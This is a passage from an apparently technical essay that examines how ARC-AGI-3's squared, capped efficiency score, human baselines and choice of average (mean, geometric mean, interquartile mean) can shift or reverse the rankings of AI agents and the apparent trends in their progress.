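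In practice the exponent may matter less than either side of this dispute assumes. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would often solve games but waste many actions. It now describes a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model, once it understands a game, usually plays about as efficiently as people do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a similar result from a run of an open-weight system, which completed 143 of the 183 public levels with a median of 0.77 times the human's actions. More than half of the completed levels therefore earned the maximum score, and the other 40 levels earned nothing. If nearly all ratios of human to AI actions are either zero or above 1, linear and squared scores hardly differ.

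### The formula's origin in robot navigation

*ARC-AGI-3* names its inspiration as Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL, a standard score for robots and simulated agents that have to find their way to a goal. Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed it in 2018. *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation* (2019) gives their definition. A failed attempt scores zero, and a successful one scores

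$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{length of the shortest possible path}}{\text{length of the agent's path}}\right)$$

SPL is the average of these scores over all attempts.

Like SPL, RHAE gives no credit for failure and partial credit for an inefficient success. But SPL is linear, so it can't be the source of RHAE's exponent. *SmallPlan* (2025) gives examples of two agents with an SPL of 0.5, one that reaches half of its goals by the shortest path and one that reaches every goal by a path twice as long as necessary. With squaring, only the second agent's score would fall, to 0.25. Squaring makes efficiency count for more relative to completion, which matters for agents that are uneven across levels.

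SPL also uses the shortest path as its reference, rather than a person's path. No agent can beat the shortest path, so 100% means perfect play and the formula's cap has little effect unless the measurements are rough. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which applies SPL to 180 navigation tasks in the video game Minecraft, computes the reference path with a search algorithm on a simplified map. It also records the agent's position only about once a second, which can make a winding path look shorter than it was. An agent could therefore appear to beat the "shortest" path.

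A perfect-play reference would mean something different in ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game, but an agent measured against that number would lose points for exploration it couldn't avoid. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles that borrows RHAE, reports one score against its ordinary reference and another against the optimal solution.

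*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticizes SPL for overlooking time. The shortest path is often not the fastest, because a robot may lose time on tight turns, and SPL doesn't penalize pausing or turning on the spot. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar limitation, since an agent can think for as long as it likes between actions.

### Did squaring create the scores below 1%?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, and critics blamed the formula. They argued that a model could solve a good part of the benchmark somewhat inefficiently and still score near zero, because squaring turns 10% into 1%. The published rules make this claim testable, because they limit how inefficient a successful agent can be.

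To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run when the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. ARC Prize's example of an agent that takes 100 actions where a human takes 10 could not happen in an official run, which would end after 50. If the same median is the baseline, every completed level has an efficiency ratio of at least 0.2 and a squared score of at least 4%.

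Let $T$ be the total score and $W$ the share of level weight that the agent completed, averaged over all games. Each completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so

$$T \ge 0.04\,W \quad\text{and therefore}\quad W \le 25\,T$$

Opus 4.6 has the best launch score in the April version of the paper, at 0.50%. This means it completed at most 12.5% of the level weight.

The linear score has a ceiling too. Any ratio $e$ of at least 0.2 satisfies $e \le 5e^2$, so removing the square can multiply a level's score by five at most. The same is then true of the total:

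$$T_{\text{linear}} \le 5\,T = 2.5\%$$

To reach this ceiling, Opus would have had to use almost all its allowed actions on every level it completed. If it played at human efficiency on those levels, its linear score would also be 0.5%.

The critics are right that the "below 1%" headline may depend on squaring, since a linear formula might have given 2%. But the models scored so low mainly because they failed to complete levels, and squaring did not hide a model that could play most of the games.

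The calculation assumes, among other things, that the cutoff and the baseline use the same human median. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player, who is usually faster than the median, while the paper describes the cutoff in terms of the median. In the earlier example with eight players, the second-best player needed 24 actions and the median finisher 40. An agent could then take 200 actions, five times the median, before the cutoff, with an efficiency ratio of 24/200, or 12%. If every level were like that, an agent scoring 0.5% could have completed levels carrying up to 35% of the total weight, and its linear score could be up to 4.2%. If ARC Prize instead set the launch cutoff at five times the second-best player's actions, the original limits of 12.5% and 2.5% apply.

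A looser limit needs no assumption about the cutoff. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so the linear score can't exceed the square root of the squared score:

$$T_{\text{linear}} \le \sqrt{0.005} \approx 7.1\%$$

An agent would reach 7.1% only if it completed every level of every game and took about 14 times as many actions as the human on each level. This limit holds for either baseline, as long as both scores use the same one and the linear score has an equivalent cap.

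The extra weight on later levels can hide more than squaring does. Early levels carry little weight, so levels with 12.5% of the total weight can make up a much larger share of all levels. If every game had six levels, a model could complete 30% of all levels without going over 12.5% of the weight, by completing level 1 in every game and level 2 in about four fifths of them. Even so, the average linear score with all levels weighted equally could not exceed about 6%. Counting only completed levels could give 30%, but only in the extreme case where the model finishes each level just before the cutoff.

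### What the cutoff costs

These limits describe the runs that ARC Prize scored, with the cutoff in place. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the cutoff has a negligible effect, because an agent that needs more than five times the human's actions would score almost nothing on the level without it. That is correct for the level where the agent stops, but the levels come in a fixed order, so the agent also loses its chance at all the later ones.

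Suppose an agent is slow to work out the rules of a six-level game, so that it would need six times the human's actions on level 1 but would then match the human on levels 2 to 6. Its game score would be 95% without the cutoff and zero with it.

One experiment in *VISTA* gives some evidence of the size of the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public games from images and scored 47.32% under the official limits of five times the human baseline and 12 hours. With limits of 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, it scored 51.66%. The experiment changed both limits at once, so it doesn't show how much of the 4.3-point gain came from the extra actions. Still, the gain is hard to call negligible for a model in the middle of the scale. It is unknown whether the launch models lost much to the action limit. They may have been stuck for good, in which case more actions would not have helped.

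### The cap and its two readings

Squaring the efficiency ratio makes a cap almost unavoidable. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that takes a human 20 actions but that an AI finds a way to finish in two. The efficiency ratio is 10, and its square is 100. Without a cap, that result on level 1 of a five-level game would add 667 percentage points to the game score, even though the level has only a fifteenth of the weight.

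ARC-AGI-3 has two caps. One limits the score on each level, originally to 100% and since April 2026 to 115%. The other limits the score on each game to the completed levels' share of the game's total level weight. *Witness* explains that good play on one level can therefore make up for inefficient play on another, but never for a level the agent didn't finish.

The paper contradicts itself on how the 115% works. Its formula applies the cap to the efficiency ratio and then squares the result:

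$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human's number of actions and $a$ the agent's. The highest possible level score would then be 1.15 squared, or 132.25%. But the text of the same paper gives a range of 0% to 115%, which implies that the cap comes after the squaring:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The formula printed in the paper, which applies the cap before squaring, is almost certainly a mistake. ARC Prize says in its scoring documentation that a level can earn "at most 1.15". *VISTA*, which used the official scoring program, gives the formula with the cap after squaring, and *Workspace Optimization* describes the official program in the same way. The strongest evidence comes from *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on another agent for these games, which recalculated 1,296 level scores from the public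 scorecards of five other systems and reproduced them with a cap of either 1.00 or 1.15, depending on the scorecard's date. If the program followed the printed formula, agents that beat the human easily would have level scores of 132%.

This slip affects anyone who implements the score from the paper. In a five-level game, an agent might reach the cap on levels 1 to 4. How inefficient can it then be on level 5 and still score 100% for the game? Levels 1 to 4 carry 10 of the 15 units of weight.

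| | Old cap of 100% | 115% cap after squaring | 115% cap before squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level score | 100% | 115% | 132% |
| Actions needed to reach it | same as the human | 7% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Weighted points from levels 1 to 4 | 10 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Score needed on level 5 | 100% | 70% | 35.5% |
| Actions allowed on level 5 | 1.0 times the human's | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

With the cap applied after squaring, the agent can use about 20% more actions than the human on the most important level and still get full marks, but it could use almost 70% more if the cap were applied before squaring.

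The tolerance is far greater on early levels. If the agent reaches the 115% cap on every other level of this game, it can use five times the human's actions on level 1 or level 2 and still score 100%. This contradicts ARC Prize's explanation, published when it raised the cap, that a score of 100% means an AI was at least as efficient as the median human on every level. That was true under the old cap. Now a score of 100% means only that the agent was at least as efficient overall in each game, as measured by a weighted average of capped level scores.

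### Equal scores, different play

The cap on each game has another effect: agents that are all better than the reference human look the same. *VISTA* reports that Claude Opus 5.0 scored 100% on each of the 25 public games, using 7,302 actions where the human baselines add up to 17,135. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on 24 of them. Here are three of the 24:

| Game | Human baseline | Claude Opus 5.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Score of both |
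|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0r0 | 1,107 | 219 | 224 | 100% |
| g50t | 879 | 338 | 486 | 100% |
| bp35 | 651 | 521 | 534 | 100% |

In g50t, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 44% more actions than Claude for the same score. Over all 24 games it needed 17% more, but the scores reflect neither difference. Claude's scores also don't reflect that it used a fifth of the human's actions in m0r0 but four fifths in bp35.

Claude's total is 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 99%. The whole difference comes from the game ls20, where GPT-5.6 Sol took 1,135 actions against a human baseline of 776 and scored 75%. The models tied on the other 24 games because of the cap, so the totals are not evidence that Claude was slightly more efficient on every game.

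Removing the cap would let games like m0r0 dominate the average, because a fivefold advantage becomes a score of about 2,500% after squaring. A logarithmic score would avoid this problem and still show how far Claude is ahead of the human, which is 2.3 doublings in m0r0 and 0.3 in bp35. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of actions next to the score, as *VISTA* does.

### A squared score without a human

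The squared formula has also spread to a benchmark with no human baseline. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tests agents on AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinths, and scores them with a measure named RHAE70. Each labyrinth comes with a step budget $m$ from the benchmark's developers. The score for a solved labyrinth is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{0.7\,m}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

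and an unsolved labyrinth scores zero. The reference is thus 70% of the budget. Rodionov chose that figure because the developers said that their budgets contained some slack, and based it on their internal playthroughs. He is open about its status, calling it "not a calibrated human baseline". But the "H" in the name still stands for "human", and a reader who sees an RHAE70 of 50% could easily take it for a comparison with people.

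The choice of 70% affects the scores considerably. With a budget of 100 steps, an agent that uses all 100 gets 49%. If Rodionov had chosen 80%, the same agent would get 64%. Every score up to about 77% would rise by a factor of 1.31, and higher scores would rise by a smaller factor because they would reach the cap of 100%.

The reference also determines what the average measures. Agents may use up to five times the budget per run. If the reference were set at that limit, every solved labyrinth would score 100%, and the average would equal the completion rate. With a lower reference, fewer labyrinths reach the cap, so efficiency affects the average more.

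Rodionov also reports how many labyrinths each agent solved within the full budget, a threshold score that doesn't depend on the 70% or the exponent. Like other threshold scores, it exaggerates small differences near the cutoff. With a budget of 100 steps, going from 99 steps to 101 turns a pass into a fail, while RHAE70 would only drop from 50% to 48%. Publishing both scores lets readers check whether an improvement depends on the invented reference.

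## Averaging over tasks: when rankings reverse and when they cannot

On a single task, the baseline and the formula can't change which agent wins. If agent A needs fewer actions than agent B, A has the higher efficiency ratio against any baseline, and it stays ahead if the evaluator squares both ratios or takes their logarithms. But most published scores are averages over many tasks, where B's lead on one task can offset A's lead on another. The baseline and the exponent both affect how much each lead counts.

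### The baseline as a hidden weight

Suppose agent A needs 20 actions on one task and 90 on another, while agent B needs 40 on each. Here are their average efficiency ratios with two sets of baselines:

| Human baselines | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 actions | 30.6% | 25% | A |
| 10 and 30 actions | 41.7% | 50% | B |

The agents' play is identical in both rows. Only the reference human on the second task has changed, and that reverses the ranking.

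To see why, write $h_i$ for the human's actions on task $i$ and $a_i$ for the agent's. The average over $n$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \times \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Each task's score is $1/a_i$, which depends only on the agent, multiplied by the baseline $h_i$, so the baseline acts as a weight. Tripling the baseline on the second task therefore affects the ranking as much as counting that task three times. In this example, B takes the lead once the second baseline is more than 1.8 times the first. With squared ratios, the weights are $h_i^2$, so tripling a baseline is like counting the task nine times.

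Even when an evaluator nominally weights every task equally, some tasks can count much more than others. When ARC Prize changed its human baseline from the second-best player to the median finisher, it also gave more weight to the levels where the median finisher was much slower than the second-best player.

Averaging human-normalised scores gives each raw point more weight in games where the gap between the human and random scores is smaller, such as Double Dunk.

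Averages of relative improvements have the same property. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a paper on improving the skills that language models use, reports an average gain of 36.1% over direct prompting across 19 combinations of model and benchmark. It warns that a combination with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. For example, an improvement from 2% to 4% is a gain of 100%, while one from 60% to 66% is a gain of 10%.

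### The geometric mean

The geometric mean removes the hidden weights. It multiplies the $n$ ratios and takes the $n$th root, instead of adding them and dividing by $n$. In the example above, agent B leads by a factor of 1.06 with both sets of baselines (25% to 23.6% with one, 43.3% to 40.8% with the other).

This works for any number of tasks. If agent B needs $b_i$ actions on task $i$, then A's geometric mean divided by B's is

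$$\frac{\left(\prod h_i/a_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod h_i/b_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod \frac{b_i}{a_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Every $h_i$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the baselines cancel. Raising the ratios to any positive power raises the result to the same power, which can't move it across 1. The order therefore stays the same, as it should if powers are admissible transformations.

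Computer engineers had this argument about averaging computer speeds in the 1980s. They would run several programs on each machine, divide the times by those of a reference machine and average the results. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) argues that the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and that the geometric mean is the right choice.

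In an example from the textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean*, computer B takes ten times as long as computer A on one program and a tenth as long on another. The arithmetic mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so whichever computer is used as the reference appears 5.05 times as fast as the other. The geometric mean is 1, which makes the two computers equal.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that a consistent answer can still be wrong. For Smith, the faster computer is the one that finishes the work sooner. In this example from the article, both programs involve the same amount of computation, and the speeds are in millions of operations per second:

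| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time for program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks computer 1 first, although it takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to finish both programs. The geometric mean ranks computers 1 and 2 equally, although computer 1 takes nine times as long. Only the harmonic mean, which here equals total operations divided by total time, ranks the computers in order of total running time. Smith calls the geometric mean "consistently wrong" and recommends adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total.

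Smith's method also prevents the baseline from affecting the ranking. In the example with agents A and B, A needs 110 actions in total and B needs 80. Any human total divided by 80 is larger than the same total divided by 110, so B always scores higher.

Which method is better depends on whether an action on one task is worth the same as an action on another. If every action costs a dollar and the agent will face exactly these tasks, the total is the right measure, as Smith argues. According to Smith, Fleming and Wallace agree that plain times can be added. If the tasks are a sample meant to represent others of unknown length, the total mostly reflects whichever tasks happen to be long. The geometric mean then makes more sense, because halving the actions on a short task counts as much as halving them on a long one. For video-game points there is little choice, because adding points in Pong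 to points in Chopper Command makes no sense.

In practice, geometric means and sums can give nearly the same ranking. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares how much electricity language models use on seven benchmarks. It uses the geometric mean so that benchmarks with long answers don't dominate, and so that adding questions to one benchmark doesn't change the rankings. Adding up the energy figures instead gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.985 to 0.995 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order.

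### Zeros and floors

A serious weakness of the geometric mean is that a single unfinished task, scored as zero, makes the overall score zero, however well the agent did on the other tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which uses a geometric mean to score the software that connects language models to their tools, notes that its index has this property. Under a geometric mean, an ARC-AGI-3 agent that completed 182 of the 183 public levels would get the same score as one that completed none.

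A very low score also pulls the geometric mean down sharply, though less than a zero does, and some evaluators want this. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, rates each video on whether it follows the specification, is consistent and is plausible. Ratings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean as ratings of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, which is 0.6. Their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335, so the video with a severe flaw scores much lower. *VAHBench* replaces very low ratings with a small positive floor so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero.

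The floor can then decide the ranking. In the earlier AI GameStore example, an agent's score over ten games fell from 63 to 50 when the floor dropped from 1 to 0.1. A second agent that scores 55 in all ten games would rank below the first with a floor of 1 and above it with a floor of 0.1. The geometric mean removes the influence of the baseline, but on a benchmark with many failures, the arbitrary choice of floor may matter just as much.

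### A reversal from the exponent

With fixed baselines, the exponent alone can reverse the order. Suppose an uneven agent has efficiency ratios of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks, and a steady agent has 0.55 on both:

| Exponent | Uneven agent | Steady agent | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 63% | 74% | Steady |
| 1 (unchanged) | 50% | 55% | Steady |
| 2 (squared) | 41% | 30% | Uneven |
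| 3 (cubed) | 36.5% | 17% | Uneven |

The lead changes hands at an exponent of about 1.3.

The uneven agent scores 0.35 higher than the steady one on the first task and 0.45 lower on the second, so its plain average is lower. Squaring the scores stretches the upper part of the scale and compresses the lower part. The gain from 0.55 to 0.9 becomes 0.51 and the loss from 0.55 to 0.1 becomes 0.29, so the uneven agent has the higher average after squaring.

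Mathematicians call a curve that gets steeper in this way convex. For squares, the effect has an exact size:

$$\text{mean of squares} = (\text{mean})^2 + \text{variance}$$

The variance measures how far the ratios spread around their mean. It is 0.16 for the uneven agent and zero for the steady one, so the scores are 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 and 0.3025 + 0 = 0.3025. For a given mean ratio, squaring therefore gives a less consistent agent a higher score.

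ARC Prize chose this formula partly to discourage wasteful play, and squaring does penalise waste more heavily on each level. But across levels it favours an agent that is efficient on some and terrible on others over one that is mediocre everywhere, which is odd given that aim. The cap on level scores limits this advantage, because ratios above about 1.07 earn nothing extra.

Larger exponents make the average depend more on each agent's best tasks. Very small exponents bring the ranking closer to the geometric mean's, which puts the steady agent ahead by 55% to 30%.

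### Why later levels count more in ARC-AGI-3

Evaluators can also choose weights openly, as in ARC-AGI-3, which weights each level by its number. ARC Prize explains that this gives less influence to the easy early levels and more to later ones, "where mastery must be demonstrated". *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that an agent pressing buttons at random may sometimes complete the first level, so counting all levels equally would give some credit for luck.

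In a game with $n$ levels, the last level carries $2/(n+1)$ of the game's weight, which is 29% with six levels and 18% with ten. Every game counts equally in the final average, so a level with a given number counts for more in a shorter game. Level 6 carries 29% of the weight in r11l, which has six levels, but 11% in lf52, which has ten.

These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose every game has six levels. One agent completes the first three levels of every game at human efficiency and then gets stuck. Another completes 40% of the games at human efficiency and no levels in the rest. If all levels count equally, the first agent leads by 50% to 40%. Under ARC-AGI-3's weights, which favor mastering some games over starting all of them, the first agent scores only 6/21, or 29%, and falls behind the second, which still scores 40%.

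This preference is reasonable, but a level's number is only a rough guide to its difficulty. In the game cd82, three of the 11 human testers got no further than level 2, and the other eight finished the game. ARC Prize suggests that the hard part is learning how the game works at the start. The weights still make level 6 count three times as much as level 2.

The score also depends on how many levels are included. *Witness*, whose puzzle games have 20 levels each, uses the same weights but reports separate scores for the first five levels and for all 20. An agent that plays the first five levels of every game at the reference efficiency and completes nothing else gets 100% on the first score and 7% on the second. *Witness* uses the five-level score as its headline figure to emphasise how agents perform on the introductory levels.

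### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Researchers who test agents on Atari games have mostly argued about which average to use. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined the usual choices and recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the bottom and top quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

Take an agent with human-normalised scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.2, 2, 3 and 40 in eight games, where 1 is the reference human:

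| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All eight scores | 5.9 |
| Median | Halfway between 1 and 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Interquartile mean | 0, 1, 1.2 and 2 | 1.05 |

The mean mostly reflects the score of 40. The median does not depend on how large that score is, but it would also stay at 1.1 if the agent improved from 0 to 0.9 in the three games where it scored zero. The interquartile mean excludes the highest score and would still rise with that improvement.

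Agarwal and colleagues found that two agents had normalised scores above 50 in the game James Bond. In a set of 55 games, a score of 50 in one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as matching the human in every game. They also found that the ranking of well-known agents changed with the choice of average, for example between the median and the interquartile mean.

Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which an agent's scores fall short of 1, with no credit for scores above 1. Recent agents scored better on the median and the interquartile mean but not always on the optimality gap. They concluded that these agents had improved relative to humans on average but had apparently gotten worse in games where they were below human level.

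One argument for the interquartile mean is statistical. An agent's results vary between training runs, and most researchers could afford only three to ten runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five kinds of agent 100 times each on 26 games and found that the median needed about 50 to 100 runs to give reliable comparisons, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer.

A more recent reversal comes from Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*. They tested IMPALA, an established learning agent, against a version named IMPALA-Macro that chooses several actions at once. The table gives their human-normalised scores for 56 Atari games, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

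| | IMPALA | IMPALA-Macro | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.55 (16.07–17.07) | 18.01 (17.88–18.15) | IMPALA-Macro |
| Median | 2.33 (2.30–2.37) | 2.36 (2.22–2.45) | IMPALA-Macro |
| Interquartile mean | 3.17 (3.08–3.23) | 2.69 (2.66–2.71) | IMPALA |

IMPALA-Macro's lead on the median is well within the margin of error. The other two differences are much larger than their intervals and point in opposite directions. IMPALA-Macro gained in games where the scores were already very high and lost ground in the middle of the range. (The intervals come from three training runs per game, and Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from so few runs tend to be too narrow.)

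The same study's main result holds under all three averages. Ma and colleagues' own agent, RL-D², has a mean of 31.33, a median of 4.09 and an interquartile mean of 4.98, all far above those of the other six agents.

Other rankings are stable too. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained single models to play 41 Atari games from recordings of play at many skill levels, and tested whether it was better to use all the recordings or only the best 10%. The configurations ranked in the same order on the median and the interquartile mean.

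### When the order cannot change

One condition rules out every reversal described so far. If agent A completes every task that agent B completes, and never needs more actions, then A's efficiency ratio is at least as high as B's on every task, whatever the baselines are. Any increasing formula $f$ preserves this, and so does multiplying by positive weights $w_i$:

$$\sum w_i\, f\!\left(\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right) \ge \sum w_i\, f\!\left(\frac{h_i}{b_i}\right)$$

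If agent A scores at least as high as agent B on every task, A's mean score is at least as high as B's, because each term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's. The same holds for the median, the interquartile mean and the geometric mean. Capping scores can turn A's lead into a tie, but it can't put B ahead.

The condition is strict, and without it the ranking can depend on the baselines. If both agents finish every task and each is faster on at least one, an evaluator can put either agent first on the mean ratio by making the baseline large enough on a task where that agent is faster. Even RL-D² doesn't meet the condition, since it beat all the other agents in only 36 of the 56 games. In Asterix, it scored about 134,000 points against IMPALA's 362,000, so IMPALA would rank higher if Asterix had enough weight.

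A weaker condition is enough if the baselines stay fixed and all tasks count equally. If each agent's ratios are sorted from lowest to highest, regardless of task, and A's ratio is at least as high as B's at every rank, then A's average is at least as high as B's under any increasing formula. The proof is the same as before, except that it pairs the ratios by rank instead of by task. Statisticians call this condition *stochastic dominance* when A is strictly ahead at one or more ranks.

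Changing the baselines can break this weaker guarantee. Suppose both baselines are 100 actions. Agent A needs 100 actions on task 1 and 200 on task 2, and agent B needs 250 and 125:

| | A's ratios | A's mean | B's ratios | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines of 100 and 100 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Baselines of 100 and 300 | 1 and 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.4 and 2.4 | 1.4 |

In the first row, A's better ratio is higher than B's better ratio, and the same holds for their worse ratios, so A wins under any exponent. But B is faster on task 2, and tripling the baseline for that task puts B ahead.

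Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting performance profiles, curves that show what share of an agent's runs exceed each score. One agent stochastically dominates another if its curve is never lower and sometimes higher, which they report is rare in benchmarks with many tasks. In their Atari data, the agent IQN had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of at least twice the human score, but fewer above lower thresholds. Neither agent dominated, so the choice of scoring formula could affect which came first.

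Even a lead that looks overwhelming may fall just short of dominance. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compared three agents that each had about two hours of practice in 26 Atari games. BBF is an existing agent with a large neural network, Scaled BBF has a much wider network, and MeanQ-BBF averages the estimates of five BBF networks. Feigenbaum and colleagues write that MeanQ-BBF "overwhelmingly dominates" Scaled BBF across the full range of scores.

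In the paper's table of average scores per game, however, MeanQ-BBF is not always ahead. When each agent's 26 results are sorted and compared rank by rank, MeanQ-BBF is ahead at 23 ranks and behind at three. Scaled BBF reaches at least 35% of the human score in 18 games and MeanQ-BBF in 17, so an evaluator who counted games by that threshold would rank Scaled BBF higher. Almost nobody would choose that threshold, so the claim is fair in practice, but it doesn't hold for every possible formula.

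### A sensitivity table

When no agent dominates, an evaluator can recalculate the scores under several reasonable choices and publish all of them in a sensitivity table. The table shows which choices affect the ranking.

The table below does this for BBF and MeanQ-BBF, using Feigenbaum and colleagues' average scores for each game. The last two columns change only the human baseline for Breakout, from 30 points to 25, which is a small change in a game with a maximum of 864.

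| | BBF | MeanQ-BBF | BBF, new baseline | MeanQ-BBF, new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| Mean of squares | 11.8 | 10.3 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Mean, capped at 1 per game | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean of squares, capped at 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mean of the middle 14 games | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

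MeanQ-BBF leads in 11 of the 14 comparisons. (Feigenbaum and colleagues' own interquartile mean, which uses individual runs instead of averages per game, is 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF and 0.84 for BBF.)

All three of BBF's wins depend on Breakout, where it scored almost twice as much as MeanQ-BBF. When scores are squared and not capped, Breakout alone makes up 45% of BBF's total. Without Breakout, MeanQ-BBF leads on both the mean and the mean of squares.

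The plain mean is almost no evidence of which agent is better, since changing one human score by five points reverses the ranking. MeanQ-BBF's results in Breakout also varied so much between training runs that they alone give its overall mean a standard error of about 0.06, twice its lead over BBF.

The geometric mean can also mislead, because it can give a lot of weight to a small difference between agents that both failed at a game. In Private Eye, the human scored 69,571, MeanQ-BBF 60, BBF 33 and random play 26.6. MeanQ-BBF beat random play by five times as many points as BBF did, and the geometric mean counts that as a fivefold advantage. This game accounts for more than half of MeanQ-BBF's lead in geometric mean, measured in logarithms, and leaving it out cuts the lead from 12% to 5%. Scaled BBF has no geometric mean, because it scored below random play in this game.

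A good sensitivity table includes only choices that someone would seriously defend, and the evaluator should pick them before seeing the results. Several rows may test nearly the same thing, so the number of rows an agent wins doesn't give the probability that it is better.

It also helps to recompute the ranking with one task or benchmark left out at a time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which combines several benchmarks of how AI models affect their users, found that giving each benchmark equal weight changed parts of the ranking, especially for harmful effects. But the model Terra kept its advantage on harmful effects whichever benchmark was left out. *ImpactBench* recommends publishing such checks and the results for each benchmark alongside the overall score.

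## How the reference and the formula bend trend lines

The scoring formula also affects how fast AI models seem to improve. Suppose an agent's efficiency ratio doubles every year, from an eighth to parity:

| Year | Efficiency ratio | Linear score | Squared score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 12.5% | 1.6% | −3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 25% | 6.3% | −2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 50% | 25% | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

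The logarithmic score rises by one every year. The linear score gains 12.5 points in the first year and 50 in the last. The squared score gains less than 5 points in the first year and 75 in the last, so someone who saw only that column might think the agent had made a breakthrough in year 4.

Raising the ratio to a power $p$ divides the doubling time by $p$. The linear score here doubles every 12 months and the squared score every six. The date of parity is the same for every exponent but depends on the reference human. If that person had needed half as many actions, every ratio would be half as large and the agent would reach parity a year later.

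ARC-AGI-3's cutoff would bend the trend in the squared scores further. Official runs stop at five times the human's number of actions, and in year 1 the agent needs eight times as many. Its scores would therefore be 0%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%, and it would seem to have no ability until year 2.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and seemed to appear abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric often produced these apparent jumps.

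Their argument starts from tasks that count an answer as correct only if every part is right. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build on it with a simple formula. If a model has a chance $p$ of getting each token right (a token is a word or part of a word), and an answer has $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^T$$

If we make the simplifying assumption that each token is correct independently with probability $p$, a ten-token answer is fully correct with probability $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.8 then lifts accuracy from 3% to 11%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts accuracy from 35% to 90%. The exponent of 10 bends the trend line far more than ARC-AGI-3's exponent of 2. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jumps in arithmetic scores became gradual improvements.

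Jason Wei, who had led the best-known paper on emergence, answered that people often need the exact result. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models stay at chance level on some tasks until training reaches a certain point, even under smoother metrics. So all-or-nothing scoring explains some of the jumps, but probably not all. Wei's point doesn't conflict with Schaeffer's, because an all-or-nothing score can show when a model becomes useful, and a smoother score may give earlier warning of it.

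### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The rise in official ARC-AGI-3 scores appears very sudden. The best model scored 0.50% at the March launch. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard setup, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100% by November, though with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

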